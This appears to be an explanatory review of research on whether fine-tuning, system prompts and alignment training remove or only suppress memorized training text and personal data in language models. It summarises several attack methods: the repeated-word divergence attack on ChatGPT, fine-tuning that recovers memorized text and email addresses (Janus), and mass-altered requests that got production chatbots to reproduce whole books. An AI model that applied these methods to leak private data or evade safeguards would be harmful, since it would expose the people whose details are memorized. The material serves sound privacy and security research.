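# Limits of fine-tuning and prompting as safeguards against privacy leaks and harmful outputs in language models

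## What do fine-tuning and prompts change in a model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots, search tools and coding assistants run on such models, but the training that makes them useful also causes two problems. A model may repeat personal details or whole passages from the text it learned from. It may also help with tasks its developer wants it to refuse, such as building a weapon. Developers mostly try to prevent these problems with fine-tuning, which trains the model further, and prompting, which adds written instructions to the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, while prompting changes only its input, and this difference explains much of what each can prevent.

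### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, its neural network computes a score for every token that might come next, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The network consists of layers of simple connected units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and large models have billions of them.

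The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called the temperature, T. If token v has score y(v), its probability is e^(y(v)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, sampling uses the network's original probabilities. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, while higher values make unlikely tokens more probable.

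The rule for picking each token can determine whether a model outputs private text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, got the first 36 right, missed the next because the correct token ranked second, and did not return to the passage. With the same weights and prompt, random sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens reproduced the whole passage about one time in six.

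### How developers train a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each position, the training algorithm takes the probability the model gave to the actual next token and computes its negative logarithm, called the loss. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. This procedure does not distinguish a home address from a recipe, so any text that helps prediction can leave a trace in the weights.

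Fine-tuning continues from there on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example requests with good answers, and training lowers the same kind of loss on those answers. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns these judgements into a reward, while direct preference optimization learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Alignment training is either kind of fine-tuning when a developer uses it to make a model helpful and to make it refuse harmful or privacy-violating requests.

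Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the network computes with W + BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B and A at a width ("rank") of 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many.

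### The input step, the network and the decoding step

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) represents a deployed model as f = (h, π, g). The input step h prepares the user's message x, for example by putting it in a template. The network π uses its weights to turn h(x) into probabilities for the next token. The decoding step g turns those probabilities into text.

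A system prompt, the block of instructions that a deployer places before the user's messages, is part of h. So is any other prompt conditioning, including the learned vectors that some methods place in the input instead of words. Such a prompt can greatly shift the probabilities because it changes the input to π. But it doesn't change the weights, so deleting it restores the earlier behaviour exactly. Hu and colleagues write that when a prompt is meant to make a model forget something, the information is "never removed—only masked".

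The same holds for a changed decoding rule, which alters g and leaves π as it was. An output filter, a program that checks the text and blocks some of it, fits here too if g covers everything that happens after the network has done its work. (A filter on incoming requests belongs to h.)

Of these methods, only fine-tuning changes π. LoRA does this by adding matrices beside the original weights, which stay unchanged. The network computes something different while the added matrices are in place, and deleting them restores the old model unless someone has merged them into the original weights. Commercial products usually combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell from outside which one stopped a given answer.

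### Suppression and removal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but doesn't necessarily delete anything. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes suppression from removal, two aims that people often treat as one. Suppression makes an output less likely but leaves the information or ability behind it in the model, while removal eliminates the influence of the data. A demanding test for removal is whether the model behaves as if the data had never been in its training set, even when someone later probes it or trains it further.

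The standard for removing data from a model is a new model trained from scratch without that data. Developers can delete a record from a training set much as they would from a database, but once training has blended it into the weights, there is no separate entry to delete. Retraining discards all the earlier work and is usually too expensive for a large model. Most "unlearning" methods for language models, which try to make a trained model forget chosen data without starting again, therefore aim to suppress the data rather than remove it. Bogen and colleagues think these methods resemble alignment training more than forgetting.

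Even removing information from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't output it. A model that was never trained on a certain phone number may still produce it, because it has learned from many others. Bogen and colleagues also describe a case in which a person's records are gone from the training set, but a user supplies some facts about them, the model combines these with what it learned from similar people, and the output discloses something about the person's health. For harmful abilities, it is less clear what removal would even mean. Knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is a pattern spread over a lot of ordinary chemistry rather than a discrete item like an address, and nobody can say exactly which documents would have to be removed.

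In terms of h, π and g, a prompt or a filter can only suppress what a model has learned. Fine-tuning could in principle either suppress or remove it, and a polite refusal looks the same in both cases.

### What can leak

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists five types of privacy incident related to language models, some of which, such as a data breach at the provider, barely involve the model. Three kinds of leak matter for judging fine-tuning and prompts.

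One is the leak of memorized training data. Memorization means that the weights encode a particular piece of training data, and extraction means getting the model to output that piece exactly or nearly exactly. This data is in π.

Information can also leak from the current context: earlier messages, documents that the system has fetched, or facts about the user that the provider stores to personalise replies. *PrivDrift* (2026), an audit of whether secrets that users disclose remain recoverable later in a conversation, distinguishes this from the leak of data in the model's parameters. Context arrives through h and may never have been in the training set, so retraining the model without it would not prevent the leak.

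A model can also breach contextual privacy, the principle that information should be shared only where the norms of the situation allow it. For example, an assistant that legitimately knows about a user's pregnancy should include it in a message to a midwife but probably not in one to a landlord. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) tests for such breaches with a judge model, which receives the recipient, the task and the user's stored facts, identifies which facts would be inappropriate to share, and checks whether the reply disclosed any. Such a breach is often also a leak from the current context, but the failure is one of judgement, and blocking the fact everywhere would also remove it from the message to the midwife. A breach can also be subtle. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) measures whether someone can tell from an output that a stored fact was present, even if the output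 doesn't state it.

AI privacy research has concentrated on two topics. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with training-data memorization or cryptographic protection of chats.

### Refusals, success rates and repeated attempts

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. It doesn't directly show what else the model could have written. The usual measure of how reliably a model refuses is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers.

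The term "attack success rate" is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals met rather than attacks that worked, so a tester can raise it just by trying more often. They criticize a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other scored 31% with only one.

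An attack's measured success rate also depends on what counts as an answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a harmful request into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% when a grading model rated replies on whether they were specific and convincing. On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Rates from different studies are worth comparing only if the studies use the same number of tries and the same standard of success.

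Repetition deserves a calculation of its own. Suppose a leak has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a safeguard holds 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance passes one half at attempt 693. Hayes and colleagues checked this formula on 250 training passages, generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies matched. They add that someone who can verify a card number elsewhere needs the model to output it only once.

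The formula assumes that p is the same for every request, but real requests vary. If half of them leak 0.2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 0.1%, but only about 43% of requests will have leaked after 1,000 attempts each. The average from single attempts is therefore not enough to distinguish this case from a uniform 0.1% rate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested refusals by sending 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. The stricter grader found no successes when each request was tried once. When each was tried 100 times at an ordinary temperature, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand gave 42%. Some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the grader wrongly accepted. The researchers suggest that alignment may give "probabilistic suppression", but they stress that this is an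 interpretation of the model's behaviour, not evidence about what its weights contain.

### Who the safeguard has to stop

An ordinary user controls the message x and little else, though some services let users set the temperature. The provider keeps h, π and g on its own machines and can limit how often anyone tries, which caps n in the formula above.

A customer of a fine-tuning service has more influence over π than someone who only writes prompts, but never holds the model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads data, the provider runs the training with settings it chooses, and the resulting model stays on the provider's servers. Some customers upload harmful examples deliberately, and others do so without noticing. Providers can screen the data, but they don't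 usually repeat alignment training after fine-tuning, because doing so for every customer is too expensive and may undo the changes the customer paid for.

Access to fine-tuning is narrowing in places. OpenAI lists restricted access to self-serve fine-tuning from January 6, 2027. Active customers can start training jobs until then, and models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model, according to a company notice quoted in the developer-forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft, however, has told current customers that they can keep training two older OpenAI models on its platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

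Whoever holds a model's weights has the most control over it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then drop the system prompt, run the network without a filter and fine-tune it on whatever they like. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that the developer can't see any of this or recall the release, and that one altered copy can spread to many users. The only protection against such a person is what training has put into π or kept out of it. Running and tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which limits who can do this, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

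## Does alignment training remove memorized text?

Most of the evidence suggests that alignment training suppresses memorized text rather than removing it. Researchers have recovered long stretches of training text from aligned chatbots that seemed to have memorized very little on the usual tests. The main contrary evidence is that one coding model lost more than half of its extractable passages after fine-tuning, though nobody has shown that those passages are gone from its weights.

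### How researchers measure memorization

The standard test uses a 100-token passage from a model's training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 English words), called the prefix, and checks whether it produces the next 50, called the target or suffix, word for word. With greedy decoding, the result for each passage is a yes or a no.

Shorter matches are weak evidence of memorization, because a fluent model can write common phrases without having memorized any particular document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) looked for the length beyond which a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. They compared a large training dataset with news articles written after its creation and, excluding direct quotations, found no shared run longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that to 50 tokens to be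 safe. They also discarded strings with little variety, such as lists of numbers, which can match by accident at almost any length.

A yes or a no hides a lot. The Pythia passage described earlier failed the greedy test, yet random sampling sometimes produced it. Probabilistic extraction, the method Hayes and colleagues used there, computes the chance of getting the whole target. That chance is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

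p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, the probability p of generating the whole passage is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 0.9 per token it is about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. A small drop in the probability of each token can make a long passage much rarer, even when every correct token remains highly likely. Testers can find p by running the network once over all 100 tokens and reading off the probability of each, without generating thousands of samples.

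Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or about 87% per token. To check that chance matches don't meet this threshold, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the training cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The only passages that met it were copyright notices and popular quotations, which also appear in many other places. In one of the novels, p for every other passage was more than a trillion times smaller than the threshold.

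Exact matching is also too strict, since a private letter reproduced with one comma out of place is still a leak. A follow-up by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, tested on an older model, Llama 1 13B. The model's most likely continuation, with a probability of 14.8%, differed from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the greedy test would count it as a failed extraction. The exact text had a probability of 14.3%, and another close variant had 6.7%. Together, the three have a probability of about 36%, two and a half times the verbatim figure. There are too many other variants to score them all, so the researchers developed a search algorithm that estimates the total.

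All of these tests assume that the tester already has the text. Someone looking for unknown text recovers less. Nasr and colleagues used short random prompts to generate several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open research model. They recovered only 35% of the passages that the prefix test had shown were memorized, along with some that it had missed. Extracting a passage is therefore good evidence that it is in the weights, but failing to extract it does little to rule that out.

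### What open-weight models retain of particular books

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They moved the 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted target. They used base models, which continue text and have not been trained as chatbots, so the results show what models memorize in pretraining, before any alignment training.

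Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized more than any other, reproduced only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But its coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it had memorized effectively all of *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4%.

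About 43% of *Harry Potter* falls within passages that Llama 3.1 70B would complete exactly at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract the whole book in a single run. They supplied the opening words and used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations and follows the most probable. The model generated everything after the opening except the chapter headings, which the program inserted. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call this an extreme case, and the same method would not reproduce most of the other books they tested.

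How much of the same book is memorized also varies widely between models. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Meta trained both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, yet at a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 25% in Llama 1 and 91% in Llama 3.1. Memorization therefore depends on something about how developers train the model, as well as on whether the book is in the training data.

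Prompt length also affects the result. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For some other books, longer prefixes barely increased coverage, so the test seems to distinguish memorized text that is hard to extract from text that was never memorized.

Larger models usually memorize more, though this trend is less reliable for individual books. For example, Pythia 12B memorized slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Duplication also strongly affects memorization. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations with many copies online. Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could still complete lines from the Bible and a Barack Obama speech that one of the books quoted.

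Duplication in the training data can sharply increase memorization. In a controlled experiment reported in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B, an open coding model, on 20,000 Java files and tested it on passages from them. Fine-tuning raised the share of passages the model completed exactly by 5 percentage points for passages that occurred once, 28 for those that occurred twice and 42 for those that occurred three times. Removing duplicates before training is an obvious remedy, but it has to be thorough. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of Pythia, models trained on deduplicated data produced only slightly less memorized text in total, which the researchers attribute to deduplication that was too coarse.

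### How often ordinary users see memorized text

OpenAI called regurgitation, the repetition of training text in a model's output, a "rare bug" when the *New York Times* sued it (Fortune, 2024). Figures from the litigation support the claim that it is rare. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim cases, a rate of 0.00012%. The news organisations' experts found similar or lower rates for individual publications, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

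The plaintiffs' experts also tried to provoke regurgitation with more than 250 million prompts, some of them sent to models that the public can't use. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

A rate of 0.00012% is low, though it would still mean about 1,200 cases in a billion conversations. The low rate matters when a publisher claims to have lost readers, but it is much weaker evidence about what the weights contain. Few people open a conversation by typing the start of a memorized article, and the logs come from a complete product in which other safeguards may have stopped some outputs.

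### Recovering training data from ChatGPT

ChatGPT was the first prominent case in which alignment seemed to have stopped a model from revealing memorized text. Nasr and colleagues first prompted models with five random tokens from Wikipedia and searched the output for memorized text, a method that worked on every base model they tried. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a memorized run of 50 or more tokens. The figure was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high, for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to hold conversations.

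The chat format partly explains this. The service puts the user's text into a template that ends with a marker opening the model's turn, so the model can't simply continue from the user's last word. Alignment training adds another obstacle, because the model may decline or sidestep the request. When asked to continue a sentence it had memorized about the number of staff at the BBC, ChatGPT replied that the user hadn't provided complete information.

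The researchers looked for a prompt that would make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot, to find out whether it had memorized more text than it normally output. When given a long, repetitive task, ChatGPT would do it for a while and then start producing unrelated text. They call this divergence. Much of the unrelated text was nonsense, but some was training data, word for word. With this kind of prompt, ChatGPT emitted memorized text 150 times as often as before, and about three times as often as the instruct model.

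The queries cost about $200. They yielded 27,171 different memorized passages, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the work. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Other outputs contained poems, computer code and an email signature with someone's contact details. The 2023 version reports that 16.9% of about 15,000 outputs contained memorized personal information.

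OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers needed another way to check that the text came from it. They merged four large public training datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and counted an output only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in the collection exactly. This method misses any text OpenAI used that isn't in the collection. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, while the automatic check had found 70.

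In the most informative check, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest memorized passages that ChatGPT had already output, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and asked ChatGPT and the instruct model for the ending. ChatGPT gave the exact ending in 3.5% of cases and the instruct model in 75%. ChatGPT's earlier outputs show that all of these passages were in its weights, but this standard test would have missed more than nine in ten. OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the passages they share most likely date from pretraining and survived later training.

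This is strong evidence that alignment training can hide memorized text without deleting it, but training may still delete some text. The researchers could choose only from passages that ChatGPT had revealed, so their sample could not include any that training had erased.

Nobody knows exactly why the repetitive task worked. During pretraining, developers join many documents with a marker between them, and models learn to disregard what came before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one repeated token has a similar effect. In Llama 7B, they found that the network's internal signals for such a run became increasingly like those for the marker that begins a new text. But Llama 7B didn't output training data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

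The attack also worked poorly on most models tested. It failed against GPT-4. All 12 open models in the 2025 version diverged, but almost never into memorized text, and $113 of queries to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro yielded fragments of only 23 training documents.

Fine-tuning proved a more general method. Through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service, the researchers trained the models on 1,000 examples of continuing a text from its first few tokens, which is close to what a model does in pretraining. This cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They tried two sets of examples, one of ordinary documents and one of passages that the divergence attack had already extracted. They also ran the experiment on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat. The table gives the share of output tokens, across 1,000 short prompts, that belonged to memorized runs of at least 50 tokens, excluding text from the fine-tuning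 examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After tuning on ordinary documents | After tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

A thousand examples can't have taught GPT-3.5 thousands of words of unrelated web text, so the text must already have been in its weights. The Llama 2 result is less clear, because the base model scored 4.11% before alignment and the chat version reached only about a third of that after fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the rest may be memorized but hard to extract, though the numbers would be the same if Meta's alignment training had erased some of it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues have since used fine-tuning to recover long passages of books from newer models (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*).

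Nasr and colleagues discovered the divergence attack on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI then blocked the attack, and 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had started flagging requests to repeat words forever. The researchers thought the fine-tuning attack would be harder to block without major changes to the service, though OpenAI's coming restrictions on self-serve fine-tuning should prevent many outsiders from using it. Their web summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, warns developers that testing only the aligned model can mask vulnerabilities.

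### Extracting books from production models

The passages from ChatGPT were mostly short and random. Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial systems. They gave each system the opening of a book, often just its first sentence, and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. Once a system had complied, they only asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

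Their measure counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, as a share of the whole book. The table shows the best run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and its last column gives the cost of the continuation stage.

| System | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
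| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers chose different settings for each system, partly to get past output filters, and they warn against using the results to compare the systems' overall risk. *Harry Potter* is one of the most heavily memorized books tested so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of three others (*1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*), but most of the experiments on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. Extraction failed at the first step on all four systems for one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*. It failed in the same way for a control novel published in July 2025, after all of the training cutoffs.

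GPT-4.1 resisted extraction best, but its refusals are hard to interpret. It stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, yet the researchers could extract other memorized text by starting from later chapters of the books, so stopping there didn't mean it had memorized nothing more. It also sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled the identical one. With *A Game of Thrones*, it didn't refuse at first, but wrote new prose that followed the plot and used the characters' names. None of this prose counted as extraction, and the model may have retained the story without the wording.

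These experiments tested whole products, so they can't isolate the effect of alignment training. They do show that long passages of some books were in the weights of all four systems after training was complete. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

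### Can fine-tuning make a model forget?

The best evidence that fine-tuning can remove memorized text comes from the StarCoder2 experiment. Salerno and colleagues collected 1,000 Java passages from the model's pretraining data, separate from the files they used for fine-tuning. They gave the model 250 tokens of each passage and asked for the next 50. The 15B base model completed 54.9% of the passages exactly, and after three passes over the 20,000 new files it completed 23.5%. The two smaller versions of StarCoder2 showed similar drops. The fine-tuning trained the models to complete lines of Java and did not target the tested passages.

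That is a large effect for a fairly ordinary kind of fine-tuning. This was not alignment training, which might have a larger or smaller effect. The result is more striking because every tested passage had more than three copies in the pretraining data, which normally makes memorized text more likely to persist. Whether the model still stores the passages it stopped reproducing is a separate question.

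One reason for doubt is that the model's answers remained fairly close to the originals. Exact matches fell by 57%, but BLEU, a measure of partial overlap, fell by only 22%, from 0.79 to 0.62. Some of that overlap would exist without memorization, since Java is repetitive and a good coding model can guess much of it. But the test used greedy decoding, so a passage no longer counted as a match if even one of its 50 tokens went from most likely to second most likely.

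The changes during training are harder to reconcile with deletion. With 100-token prefixes, StarCoder2-7B completed 39.5% of the passages before fine-tuning and 1.5% after the first pass over the new files. The rate then rose to 11.0% after the second pass and 11.6% after the third. The researchers had kept the tested passages out of the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have relearned them, except perhaps from similar boilerplate in the new files. At least some of the passages had probably remained in the weights. Salerno and colleagues think the model was still adjusting to unfamiliar data during the first pass. If fine-tuning were steadily overwriting the old text, more training should leave less of it, but the second and third passes did not reduce extraction much further for any of the three model sizes.

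The decline also depended on the kind of text. Extraction from the 15B model fell from 76% to 12% for software licences, and from 81% to 29% for dictionaries and other blocks of stored data. Licences may have fallen further because all of the new files came from projects under strong copyleft licences, which StarCoder2's developers had left out of pretraining. After training on thousands of copyleft notices, the model may produce one of them where it used to produce something else. The old licence could still be in the weights but no longer be the most likely output.

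Salerno and colleagues don't report two measurements that would help settle the question. The first is the probability of each passage before and after fine-tuning, compared with that of similar code the model never saw. A deleted passage should be no more likely than an unseen one. The second is whether a little more training on unrelated files brings the passages back, as it did with GPT-3.5. Salerno and colleagues recovered 23.5% with a single prompt and a single greedy attempt, so that figure is a lower limit on what the fine-tuned model still remembers.

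## Can later fine-tuning bring back personal data?

In *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT's Model*, the New York Times journalist Jeremy White described an alarming email he received in November 2023 from Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University Bloomington. Zhu had got White's address from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhu's team had obtained work and personal email addresses for more than 30 Times employees in the same way.

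ChatGPT normally refused such requests, so the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They supplied a short list of Times employees with verified email addresses, and the tuned model produced addresses for others. The Oman Observer's syndicated version, *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), reports that 80% of the work addresses were correct. Many of the personal addresses were wrong, some by only a few characters.

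OpenAI replied that safe fine-tuning was very important to it and that it trains its models "to reject requests for private or sensitive information about people", but the team had bypassed that training. Since May 2026, OpenAI has not let new customers train models through the service.

Work email addresses are easier to guess than personal ones because employers often use one format for everybody, so a model that has seen a few examples can work out other addresses from people's names. Researchers have since tried to separate recall from such guessing, and their results suggest that fine-tuning can bring back personal data that a model had stopped producing. The clearest evidence comes from small models and from data with a regular pattern.

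### The Janus experiments

Zhu's team published its method in *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023). Nasr and colleagues had fine-tuned ChatGPT and recovered whatever web text the model happened to produce, whereas Janus is mainly used to extract a particular fact about a particular person.

Neural networks tend to get worse at earlier tasks as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model may learn a person's address in pretraining, then stop producing it after training on much more text. Chen and colleagues suspected that training on a few pairs of names and addresses could restore many others. They fine-tuned a model on a handful of known pairs, stopped before it just memorized them, and asked it for other people's addresses.

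Most of their tests used staff emails from the energy company Enron, which were made public by a US regulator. The collection has about 500,000 messages and appears in several models' training data. After fine-tuning on just 10 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the right address for 69.9% of 1,000 other people. Chen and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. With these, the untuned model offered an address 83.4% of the time, but none was correct, so refusal was not the only thing preventing it from giving the right addresses.

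Llama 2 7B produced no correct Enron addresses, even after fine-tuning on 100 pairs. Chen and colleagues think Meta probably left the Enron emails out of its training data, which would fit the idea that fine-tuning recovers only what a model once learned. The result is still a little odd, because a model trained on 100 of these addresses should have been able to guess a few more.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights of GPT-3.5, so the researchers used GPT-2, a small open model, to study what happens inside the model. They trained it on the Enron pairs, then on Wikipedia articles until it seemed to have forgotten the pairs, and finally on 30 of the original pairs. In the largest version, GPT-2 XL, the recovery rate for the other addresses rose from 0.11% to 35.19%.

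They then compared the network's internal signals at each stage, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. In the smallest GPT-2, the Wikipedia training mainly changed the last layer and left the signals for the "forgotten" pairs largely intact in most layers. Fine-tuning on a few real pairs brought the last layer back close to its earlier state. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar pairs or random strings restored the signals less. This looks like suppression, though similar signals don't prove that every address was still there.

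Putting the example pairs in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on them. With 20 pairs, GPT-2 Large recovered 12.39% of the addresses when prompted and 31.67% after fine-tuning. Before the Wikipedia training, the two methods had performed about equally. A test that relies on prompts can therefore miss data that a little fine-tuning would bring back.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged the GPT-3.5 result. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) tried to fine-tune GPT-4 on two of the Janus datasets, but OpenAI's filter for harmful training data rejected both. They still got GPT-4 to disclose private addresses by fine-tuning it on other data.

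### Recall or guesswork?

The 69.9% figure probably includes many guesses because, as Chen and colleagues noted, so many Enron addresses follow directly from a person's name. When they tested only addresses outside enron.com, GPT-2 XL recovered 3.71%, about a tenth of its overall rate. The fine-tuning examples also strongly influenced the answers. When every example was a Yahoo address, nearly 90% of the model's answers were too.

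Prompting alone can exploit the same pattern. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT models, found that GPT-3.5 could reveal up to 5.23% of Enron email addresses without fine-tuning, and that it was far more vulnerable when the prompt included an example from the right email domain.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often mistook guessing for memorization. They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on data in 32 languages. For each email address or phone number, they measured how much the prompt gave away, using the longest run of characters the two shared. Given only a person's name, the largest model produced the right email address in about 0.06% of attempts. Across the three models, roughly 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly built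 from the person's name. The models recovered almost nothing when the prompt gave little away, and they could also complete addresses they had never seen if the prompt gave away enough.

This is a good reason to distrust a raw count of correct addresses. But Luo and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models further before testing them, so their results can't rule out the kind of hidden link that Janus is meant to restore.

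Numbers with no connection to a name are a better test of recall, because a model can't infer them from the name. Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on a dataset that paired usernames with nine-digit social security numbers, followed by the same Wikipedia training. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 30 of the pairs raised recovery of the other 1,618 from 0.06% to 2.08%, or from about 1 number to about 34. The rate is still low, but guessing 34 such numbers is very unlikely, so at least some of what Janus recovers must be recall.

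### Data that surfaces later in training

Personal data can also resurface when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and trained GPT-2 XL on the result. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training, gave each copy 25,000 short prompts taken at random from the web, and searched its output for addresses from the training data.

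In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, the model produced some addresses soon after training on them and later stopped. It produced others only after further training on text that didn't contain them. The researchers call this second effect assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they found. They also saw it in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B. A privacy test at one stage of training may therefore miss an address that the model produces after the next stage.

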